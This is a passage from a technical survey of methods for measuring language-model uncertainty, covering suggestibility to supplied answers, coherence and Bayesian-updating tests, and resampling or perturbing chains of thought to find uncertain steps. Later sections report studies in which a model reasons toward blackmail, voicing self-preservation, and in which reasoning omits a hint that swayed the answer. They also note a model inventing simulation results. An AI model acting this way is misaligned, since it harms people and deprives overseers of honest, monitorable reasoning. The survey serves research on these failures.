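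Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked as more persuasive than average. So did formal language, appeals to authority, sentences beginning with "Suppose" and the tone people use with small children. Statements with "might", questions and reports of what someone's brother believes ranked below average. Larger Llama and Gemma models gave way less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen models often followed the prompt whatever their size. These effects of wording are one reason to use identical wording for every candidate answer, because a "definitely" in one prompt and a "might" in another could be enough to create a difference.

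The effect of a contradicting passage also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used questions that a model answered the same way under several prompts, then added a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was told to rely only on the passage, it did about 31 points worse with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The conflict made hardly any difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. The plausible passages came from questions with more than one documented answer, so some of the fall to 33.7% may be a reasonable response to evidence.

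GPT-5.2 neither fully ignored the passage nor fully accepted it, even under clear instructions. Partial acceptance makes the value of information too small. Suppose the model in the director example accepts director A, but in half of the samples where the prompt names B, it ignores the name and answers as it would for A. The share of "born in Spain" answers under B then rises from 0.10 to 0.525. The value of knowing the director falls from 0.605 to 0.19 bits, although the model is as split over the director as before. Asking the model to *suppose* that B directed the film should make it ignore the name less often, given how supposition ranked in Du and colleagues' test.

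### Confidence in the adopted answer

Evidence suggests that a model can become more certain when it adopts a false answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three open models on 3,000 questions with no passage, with an accurate passage and with a passage that another model had rewritten to mislead. Each model gave 15 sampled answers for each question in each condition. With misleading passages, the share of correct answers clustered near zero, so the models were often consistently wrong. Among questions whose answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong, measured uncertainty became more concentrated at low values in all three models.

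The uncertainty measure is open to question. It takes the K highest raw token scores aₖ and computes

EU = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

so larger scores mean less uncertainty. But the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as 20 and 18, yet the measure is 0.10 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. Zhou and colleagues also averaged over the most confident tokens in each reply, which may include words the model had copied from the passage. The sampling result doesn't have these problems, and it is enough to show that consistent answers after a prompt supplies a fact are poor evidence that the model knew the fact.

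### Four control prompts

Four control prompts help separate these effects from real uncertainty. The tester adds each one to the target question in the same place and style as the supplied answer, and takes the same number of samples.

| Control | In the director example | What a change would point to |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact of equal length | The film's running time | An effect of added text in general |
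| A false answer | Director C, whom the model never names | Readiness to go along with the prompt |
| The model's usual answer restated | Director A | An effect of stating the fact, even when the model already knows it |
| The sub-question without an answer | "Consider who directed the film" | An effect of drawing attention to the step |

If supplying a film's running time changes the conclusion as much as supplying the director's name, the name is not responsible for the change. The irrelevant text should be neutral, not the supplied answer repeated to fill the space. Sun and colleagues repeated a false passage to match the length of a version with an added explanation, and the repetition alone made the model rely more on the passage.

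The false answer should be about as plausible as the real candidates and should lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose naming director B, who was born outside Spain, lowers the share of "born in Spain" answers from 0.61 to 0.10, and naming C, who was also born elsewhere, lowers it to 0.12. The answers change to fit whichever name the prompt gives, so the drop under B is no evidence that the model already treated B as a possible answer. The tester has to rely on the separate samples, in which B came up 40% of the time and C never did. If naming C had barely changed the share, the drop under B would be somewhat better evidence of uncertainty.

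Restating the usual answer should make little difference to a model that is sure of it and already uses it. If a model always names A when asked about the director, but restating A raises the share from 0.70 to 0.95, the model was not fully using that knowledge when it answered directly. A model that is split over the director would also show a change, so this control is informative only alongside the separate samples.

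Mentioning the sub-question without answering it can lead the model to work out a step it would otherwise skip. If this has the same effect as supplying the answer, the model could probably already produce the answer and needed only the reminder. Repeating a question seems to have little effect by itself. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on HotpotQA without documents was 42%, 42% and 43% when the prompt contained the question one, three and five times. However, that experiment repeated the target question rather than a sub-question, so the repetition didn't direct the model to any particular step.

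Comparing controls takes more samples than ranking sub-questions does. Two shares near one half can easily differ by 0.3 by chance with 20 samples per prompt, and by about 0.14 with 100.

### Repeated answers as a measure of uncertainty

Suggestibility might itself be a measure of uncertainty, if models are more easily swayed on facts they don't know. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) develops this idea with prompts that ask a question and repeat one answer many times, as if it had already been given. When the question was about the capital of the United Kingdom, London remained by far the most probable answer however often the prompt offered Paris. When the model was unsure, a few repetitions could make the repeated answer the most probable. The paper's explanation is that a model retrieves a well-learned fact from its parameters, but copies from the prompt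 when it has little to retrieve.

Their formal measure uses the model's own answers instead of a planted one. The tester samples a first answer y₁, adds it to the prompt, samples a second answer y₂, and calculates the mutual information I(y₁ ; y₂), the number of bits that the first answer reveals about the second. The argument assumes that ideal answers would be independent, because someone who knows the facts should not be swayed by hearing an earlier reply. If q is the model's distribution over answers and p is the ideal one, then

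KL(q(y₁, y₂) ‖ p(y₁) p(y₂)) = I(y₁ ; y₂) + KL(q(y₁) ‖ p(y₁)) + KL(q(y₂) ‖ p(y₂))

No term on the right can be negative, so the model's answers are at least I bits away from the ideal. Ambiguity alone does not raise I. A model that knows both operas called *Rusalka* may name each composer half the time, which gives an entropy of one bit, but I is zero if its second answer doesn't depend on the first. In the researchers' tests, the measure did about as well as semantic entropy on ordinary trivia, and better when they mixed in questions with many valid answers.

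The inequality is sound, but it does not show that the distance comes from missing knowledge. Suppose the model knows both composers and repeats the name already in the prompt 80% of the time. The mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.28 bits, so the model looks partly ignorant. The mutual information is the same if the model gives the other name 80% of the time, as a helpful assistant might when the prompt already contains one valid answer. In both cases the independence assumption fails because of how the model treats the prompt.

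The measure also misses stable errors. If a model always wrongly gives 1866 as the year Dargomyzhsky died, its second answer doesn't depend on its first, so I is zero. The distance then comes entirely from the other two terms, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth.

Planting a false answer is a weaker test than the formal measure. The models in Dutta and colleagues' study adopted many false answers to questions they could answer correctly before and afterwards. Repetition itself also affects answers. Sun and colleagues found that after models read repeated passages, their remaining errors tended to be whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt. The formal measure avoids part of this problem because it draws the first answer from the model. A model that always answers London scores zero even if a persistent user could persuade it to answer Paris. A high score is still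 only a reason to investigate further, ideally by comparing it with the score on ambiguous questions whose valid answers the model clearly knows.

### Comparing the direct answer with the weighted mixture

The controls look for particular causes one at a time. A coherence test asks whether all of a model's answers could come from a single set of probabilities. The most relevant rule here is the law of total probability:

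P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

X is the conclusion and z runs over the possible answers to the sub-question. In the director example, the right-hand side is the weighted mixture, 0.61. If the model gives 0.80 when asked directly, the gap is 0.19, and no single set of beliefs fits both numbers. The two would match if the model had given director A a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.60.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested whether seven recent models obey this law. Each item gave the model some records and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. In one item, three sources reported on whether a textile plant would close. The model had to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source was careful, the chance of closure if that source was careful, and the chance of closure if it was careless. The true values satisfy the law, apart from rounding: 0.258 × 0.114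 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the director example is 1.39 − 0.45 = 0.94, far larger than any model's average.

Answers that vary from one query to the next can also produce a gap. To check this, Potash asked some items in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained under all three.

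| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error in the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
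| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large inconsistencies can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap seems to come from unstable answers, which a tester could average out. Gemini's inconsistencies remained when the wording changed.

Gaps were close to zero when an item was a plain calculation with every number supplied. They were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the conclusion depended on several linked claims. On those items, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.16. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. Within each model, answers were no more coherent on wordings that drew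 more reasoning.

These results are encouraging for the strongest models, whose direct answers differed from their own mixtures by less than two percentage points on average. But Potash tested stated probabilities about evidence in the prompt, and sampled answers about facts the model has to recall may be less consistent.

A different test gave a less favourable result. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that each look fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, if a winning bet pays $1, someone who pays $0.60 to bet on one outcome and $0.50 to bet on the only alternative will lose $0.10 whatever happens. When the models gave each probability in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for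 almost every combination of model and rule. When they gave all the probabilities in one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Even a tiny inconsistency permits a Dutch book, so the high rates don't mean the gaps were large. The contrast between the two settings is more useful, because within one conversation a model can see the numbers it has already given and choose the next one to match. Consistent answers there may show only that it can do the arithmetic.

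### Updating on evidence

Supplying an answer is one case of giving a model new evidence, and Bayes' theorem determines how far evidence should move a belief. If a remark is four times as likely from a reader of Jane Austen as from a reader of Shakespeare, hearing it should multiply the odds of Austen by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters and none with further training to act as assistants. They read the model's token probabilities for each author before and after a remark such as "I prefer reading social observers", and for the remark given each author. They then compared

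- the expected update, log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]
- the observed update, log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

where x is the remark and c₁ and c₂ are the two authors. A perfectly Bayesian model would make the two equal every time.

Across 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between expected and observed updates generally rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved exactly a third of the right distance would still score 1. The slopes of observed against expected updates were between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in the main comparison, so the evidence about Austen would at best roughly double the odds instead of multiplying them by four. Even the best models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The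 measure may account for some of the shortfall, because the probability of a phrase also depends on how natural it sounds, and Imran and colleagues found smaller updates with less probable phrases.

Reasoning models do much better when the problem states all the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues had models identify invented proteins from experimental results and compared their beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer. Without written reasoning, models ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian answer on the simpler version of the task. The harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, and then it came close to the Bayesian answer. These results show that models can apply Bayes' theorem, which is different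 from having consistent beliefs about facts they recall.

### Beliefs that drift

Bayes' theorem also implies that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. This is the martingale condition:

E[later probability | current probability] = current probability

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it on models that reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the beginning and end of the output and assigned each a belief between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change in belief against the starting belief. The line's slope should be zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that, on average, beliefs starting at 0.8 rise by 0.05 more than those starting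 at 0.3.

The slopes were positive across models, subjects and prompts, so reasoning tended to strengthen whatever view the model began with. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. Random errors in the starting beliefs cannot explain the positive slopes, because they would push the slope below zero. But the first model may write cautiously at first and firmly at the end, and the second model would then record a strengthening belief even if the first model's leaning had not changed.

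In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one reply, so that it could see its earlier answers, and read the probability of each option before every answer. Under the martingale condition, probabilities can change within a run as long as the changes average to zero. For example, an option's probability may rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after the model picks it if it falls to 0.3 after the model picks something else, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

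The averages drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the series with five answers sampled independently from the model removed most of the drift. So did further training that rewarded the model for matching its own later predictions. A settled average is necessary for the martingale condition but not sufficient.

The drift affects repeated-answer prompting, which also puts a model's earlier answers in the prompt. If the overall probabilities shift as soon as the model sees any earlier answer, the test is partly measuring a reaction to the format. A tester can check for this by averaging the second answers over all first answers and comparing the result with the original distribution.

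### Which number is the model's uncertainty?

An incoherent model has no single uncertainty to measure. In the director example, the direct answer of 0.80 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the mixture of 0.61 has an entropy of 0.96 bits. Both entropies are for the same model and question, so a tester has to report which method they used.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of information can also depend on which formula is used. The paper calls a model coherent for a given question and update if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the update. Three formulas for the value of information agree for a coherent model but not for an incoherent one. The table applies them to the director example, where the update is learning the director's name and the average entropy afterwards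 is 0.359 bits.

| Formula | Calculation | Value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the direct answer minus average entropy afterwards | 0.722 − 0.359 | 0.36 |
| Entropy of the mixture minus average entropy afterwards | 0.965 − 0.359 | 0.61 |
| Average KL divergence of the later answers from the direct answer | 0.605 + 0.137 | 0.74 |

Different formulas can therefore rank sub-questions differently. Reason and colleagues tested this on statistical models that approximate Bayesian updating. For every approximate model they studied, data selected with the first formula were less useful on average than data selected with the second. This result supports using the mixture in the answer-supply test, as the standard formula does, but it may not carry over to language models, which they did not test.

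They also propose an incoherence ratio to compare how severe incoherence is in models that update by different amounts. It divides the squared gap by the variance of the predictions across possible updates. In the director example, that is 0.19² / 0.173 = 0.21. A model with the same gap but smaller updates would have a higher ratio. The gap also limits how much a bettor could be certain of winning from the model, here to 0.19 / 1.19, or 16% of its starting money.

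A model's answers can be incoherent and still have a common source. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 kinds of judgement or decision on each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some of the answers were probabilities, and others were choices or bets. Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number for each case from a model's answers to some of the prompts, treated that number as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers to the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable.

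This is compatible with the violations of probability rules. A model may rank patients consistently by risk while stating a 20% risk as 30% in one kind of prompt and 15% in another. Cases that range from very unlikely to very likely are easy to rank even if each number is several points off. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some of the inconsistency in weaker models arises because they express one underlying belief on different scales. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability. Rankings of sub-questions may therefore be more reliable than the exact number of bits assigned to each.

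### Coherent answers can still be wrong

A model can be perfectly coherent and still be completely wrong. Suppose it always names the wrong director and always draws the conclusion that follows from that name. It then satisfies the law of total probability exactly, because its direct answer and its mixture rest on the same mistake and are therefore equal.

The experiments show milder versions of this. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model in Potash's test, with an average gap of 0.08, but its direct answers were off by 0.34 on average. Even among items with a gap of at most 0.1, the seven models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from turning words such as "usually" into numbers, whose true values depend on what the item's designer had in mind.

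In the study by Kim and colleagues, the more settled beliefs were sometimes much less accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 50% for the distribution that emerged from a long series of answers and 78% for direct answers. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but the calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for direct answers.

A large gap, by contrast, means that at least one route is wrong. If one gives 0.80 and the other 0.61, at least one of them must be off by at least 0.095, whatever the true probability is. Potash found that direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of at most 0.1. The gap does not show which route to trust. When the gap was large, the mixture was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

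## Finding the uncertain step in written reasoning

All the tests so far start from a list of sub-questions. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers produces something like that list itself, because this reasoning, called its chain of thought, settles one small question after another. A tester can search this text sentence by sentence for the point where the final answer becomes settled. The tester can do this in four ways: force an answer partway through, let the model continue many times from the same point, replace a sentence, or add a little noise to the numbers that represent the text.

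### Forcing an early answer

The tester cuts off the chain of thought after a sentence, marks the reasoning as finished, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the model's answer. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer develops.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three open models working on mathematics, logic and science problems. At each cut they recorded the probability of the model's most likely answer. It usually rose in one large step, after a sentence the researchers call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the rise after this sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after only 13–23% of the text in Gemma 4 26B's reasoning and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's, so both models went on writing long after the answer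 had settled. These figures exclude problems the model could solve without written reasoning.

In some chains, the model had high confidence in a different answer before the boundary and later dropped it. A tester can use these provisional answers to work out which sub-question separates them from the final one. They also tend to recur. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same mathematics problem twice, typically 71% of the answers rejected in either chain were rejected in both.

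To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered some of the numbers in it. With 20% of the numbers changed, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changes came before the boundary. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the later text, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were altered, whereas altering the earlier numbers also meant removing everything after them. The later text does still affect the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong.

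### Resampling from each sentence

A forced answer shows what the model can answer now. Resampling shows where its reasoning is heading:

1. Take one complete chain of thought.
2. Keep the text up to the end of a sentence and let the model write the rest, many times, at a fixed temperature.
3. Record the share of continuations that end in each answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence and look for sharp changes in the shares.

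Suppose the target question is whether the composer of the opera *Rusalka* was alive in 1900, and the model is evenly split between Dvořák, who died in 1904, and Dargomyzhsky, who died in 1869.

| Last sentence kept | Share answering "yes" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 |
| "I need to know who composed it and when he died." | 50% | 1.00 |
| "The opera is about a water spirit." | 50% | 1.00 |
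| "The composer was Antonín Dvořák." | 95% | 0.29 |
| "Dvořák died in 1904." | 99% | 0.08 |
| "So he was alive in 1900." | 100% | 0.00 |

The leading answer's share jumps from 50% to 95% when the model names the composer, so that sentence settled the sub-question "Who composed *Rusalka*?" The tester can confirm this by going back to the end of the previous sentence and sampling the next one again. Half the time the model names Dargomyzhsky, and then only 5% of continuations end in "yes". The average over the two names is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50, the share before the jump.

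The two figures have to match, apart from chance variation, because every continuation comes from the same sampling process. The shares therefore obey the law of total probability. Forced answers and stated probabilities often violate it. Entropy falls on average by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, which is the value of information of the composer's name, measured within the model's reasoning. The date of death has a much lower value, since at most 0.29 bits of entropy remain when the model writes it.

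### Single tokens that redirect the answer

The method comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, who resampled at every token. They took a greedily decoded reply from GPT-3.5, and at each position they considered every next token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. The answer distribution at position t is then

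oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers when token w comes next.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and the distribution of answers collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The uncertain step was deciding which actress had that birthday, and the model settled it by sampling one token.

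Some forks don't correspond to any sub-question. In a school mathematics problem about energy use, the most common final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model works out its answer as it goes instead of planning it. A fork at a bracket shows a tester that the answer is unstable, but not what the model is unsure about. Forks were more common on some tasks than on others. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 43% of general exam questions and 32% of questions that combine several facts, but in none of the puzzles about tracking a flipped coin.

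Analysing each reply took about a million tokens, and 30 continuations still leave a lot of noise. If the true share stays at 50% throughout a chain of 100 sentences and a tester samples 20 continuations after each sentence, about eight neighbouring pairs will differ by 30 percentage points or more by chance, and each of them would look like a fork.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of this variation is noise. They resampled two eight-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 1.77 billion tokens. With 1,000 continuations at each token, most of the jagged movement disappeared, leaving long flat or slowly drifting stretches broken by a few sharp forks. The noise fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if nearly all of it came from sampling error.

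Continuations from neighbouring positions on a flat stretch therefore provide almost the same information, so a tester can pool them. The researchers' procedure divides the chain where it detects abrupt changes, then averages the answer counts within each segment, giving nearby positions more weight. When they resampled Llama 3 8B at every fourth token, pooling made five continuations per position as accurate as 25 unpooled ones, and 30 as accurate as about 100. Pooling no longer helped with 100 continuations per position.

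Methods that reduce the number of samples work least well near forks, where a tester most needs accuracy. Pooling gave slightly worse estimates than the raw counts around the largest forks, and sampling at wide intervals could miss a fork. Near forks, the average error rose from 0.07 with a spacing of four tokens to 0.16 with a spacing of 16. A sensible compromise is to scan the whole chain with pooling and few samples, then take many more samples around each suspected fork.

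Resampling one chain shows only the forks along that chain. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) samples several chains and merges steps that mean the same thing into a graph, which shows where the reasoning branches most. Sampling continuations from many points in the reasoning and taking the most common answer can also improve accuracy, by up to 13% on a hard mathematics competition in *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025).

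### Plans and calculations

Forced answers and resampling can pick out different sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and they ran 100 continuations from every sentence.

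One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially worked toward an answer of 20. But the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110, not 0110), so the answer is 19. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually gave 419,430 and then 19. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose steeply at that sentence. Forced answers didn't show this rise, because the model had only decided on the calculation and hadn't yet done it.

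The same pattern held across the 20 chains. Calculations changed the answer most by the forced-answer measure, while sentences that set a plan or reversed an earlier step had the most influence by the resampling measure. Resampling is therefore the better way to find the sub-question that was open, since a forced answer may change only when the model carries out a decision it made much earlier. In this example, the open sub-question was whether the method of counting four binary digits per base-16 digit was safe.

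Bogdan and colleagues' final measure needs some care when the aim is to find uncertainty. To score a sentence S, they discard the resampled sentences that mean much the same as S and compare what is left:

importance(S) = KL( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

In the *Rusalka* example, the sentence naming Dvořák scores 3.82 bits with the filter, because the share of "yes" answers is 5% after the other name and 95% after his. That score is the same whether the model is evenly split between the names or names Dvořák 99% of the time. Without the filter, the score falls from 1.20 bits in the first case to about 0.001 bits in the second, so it reflects how uncertain the model is about the name.

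Fully resampling a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of compute. For a chain of 144 sentences, generating 100 continuations per sentence at an average of about 2,100 tokens each takes roughly 30 million tokens.

### Replacing a step

A tester can insert an alternative sentence, rather than wait for the model under test to write one, and then let the model continue. The tester can write the sentence by hand or have a language model write it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues used a language model to write mistaken versions of sentences.

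*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting handwritten sentences is a poor way to test what a reasoning step does. In scenarios where a model reasons its way towards blackmailing someone, they inserted sentences that might change its mind, such as an expression of doubt or a mention of other options. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other reasoning chains, or produced by the model itself when resampled at that point. Only the resampled sentences had large effects on the outcome, sometimes preventing blackmail entirely. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines 25% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled ones. The model tends to ignore or override sentences that don't fit.

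To replace "The composer was Antonín Dvořák", a tester should use a sentence the model wrote when resampled at that point, such as one naming Dargomyzhsky. If many resamples never name another composer, there is no natural replacement, and the model was probably not uncertain at that step.

A model may also put back an idea the tester removed. After reading that Dargomyzhsky composed the opera, it might write "Wait, that was Dvořák" two sentences later and reach the same conclusion, which would make the step look unimportant. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling each time the idea returns and counting how many interventions it takes to keep it out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed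 anyone. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

This correction can exaggerate the effect of the missing sentence. It compares the original answers with those from chains in which the idea never comes back, and whether it comes back can depend on the answer the chain is heading toward. For example, a chain that is about to conclude that the composer died in 1869 is unlikely to mention Dvořák again. The near-zero result for self-preservation is fairly safe from this problem, but large effects are less so.

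### Adding noise to the input

The three methods above all require the model to write new text. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, avoid most of that cost by studying the text the model has already written. A network first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The researchers add a tiny amount of random noise to every embedding in the question and reply, and recalculate the probability of each token in the reply. They do this 20 times and score each token by how much its log-probability varies:

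Pert(xₜ) = Var( log p(xₜ | noisy embeddings of the earlier text) )

In one logic puzzle about football players swapping positions, Claire should have ended up as right midfielder, but the model wrote "left". Adding noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised the probability of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. Later, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252. Noise barely changed that figure, and the likely alternatives, "After" and "Now", led to sentences with the same meaning. A tester looking for improbable tokens would have flagged "At" and missed the mistake.

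When the noise is small, the chance that a random disturbance lowers a token's log-probability by at least c is about Φ(−c / √Pert), where Pert is the token's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The log-probability of "left" fell by about 0.1. The chance of a fall at least that large is 16% for a token with a score of 0.01 and 2% for one with a score of 0.0025.

A second version of the method uses adversarial noise, which moves the embeddings in the direction that makes the whole reply less probable. This version takes about 0.3 seconds for a reply that took 13 seconds to write.

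The researchers tested both versions in two ways. In replies that contained a mistake, they checked whether the first wrong sentence was among the 10% with the highest scores. They also looked for what they call fragile correct steps, which are right in the reply but often go wrong when the model writes them again:

risk(sᵢ) = P( new version of step i is wrong | all earlier steps are correct )

To estimate the risk, the model rewrote each flagged sentence ten times and GPT-5.6 judged the results. The table shows the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns give the highest risk among the flagged sentences in each reply, averaged over 100 replies.

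| Score used to flag sentences | First wrong step flagged, mathematics | First wrong step flagged, logic | Highest risk, mathematics | Highest risk, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 20% | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Random noise | 40% | 33% | 27% | 24% |
| Adversarial noise | 45% | 42% | 31% | 31% |

The method misses more than half the mistakes, but it narrows the search considerably, since flagging sentences at random would find the first wrong step about 10% of the time. The evidence for fragile steps is weaker. Adversarial noise beat token entropy by eight or nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points on each figure. Fragile steps still matter to a tester because checking the reasoning against an answer key would not reveal them. For example, if a model correctly writes "The composer was Antonín Dvořák" but would have named Dargomyzhsky half the time, the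 step is correct but fragile.

Adversarial noise detects slips of reasoning, such as a mistake in comparing two dates, better than errors that come from gaps in knowledge, where it is weak. On false claims in biographies, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for a method that samples several replies and checks which claims recur. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often depend little on the text before them, so disturbing that text has little effect. Adversarial noise also requires access to the model's weights, and its scores rank sentences within one reply but don't give a probability of error.

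### Why hedging words are weak evidence

Searching the chain for words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm" would take far less computation than any of these methods. Models do use such words when they express doubt. In an analysis of four models' reasoning about mathematics, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports frequencies of 73% for "wait", 33% for "maybe" and 8% for "perhaps".

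Hedges such as "wait" also appear after the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often began sentences with hedges after the commitment boundary, when it appeared to question or recheck an answer that no longer changed. This is consistent with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that sentences that backtrack were among the most influential, because they analysed only the part of each chain before the answer had settled. The word "wait" alone therefore doesn't show whether a sentence can still change the answer.

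Hedging is more informative about a whole response than about a particular step. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked which answers two large reasoning models were leaning towards, partly by reading their hidden states. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where that leaning shifted a lot. It was much less clear whether they appeared at the moment of the shift. A tester could reasonably use hedges to choose which responses to resample, but not to find the uncertain step within a response.

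Models also hedge in different words, so counts of "maybe" can't safely be compared between models' reasoning. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes an uncertainty score based on how often a model hedges relative to how often it checks its work. The method builds a separate word list for each model because a fixed list misses some models' habits.

### Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer

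All these methods examine the written reasoning, so their results depend on how closely it follows the process that produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it follows that process closely. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a chain of thought can omit something that affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and edited them to test whether the answer depended on the text. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) also found omissions in models trained to reason at length. In a typical case, a hint in the prompt moves the model towards one answer but doesn't appear in its reasoning.

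Macar and colleagues used resampling to find out how such a hint works. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions along with a remark that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They took 40 questions on which the remark was effective and picked one chain for each that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain and let the model continue 100 times.

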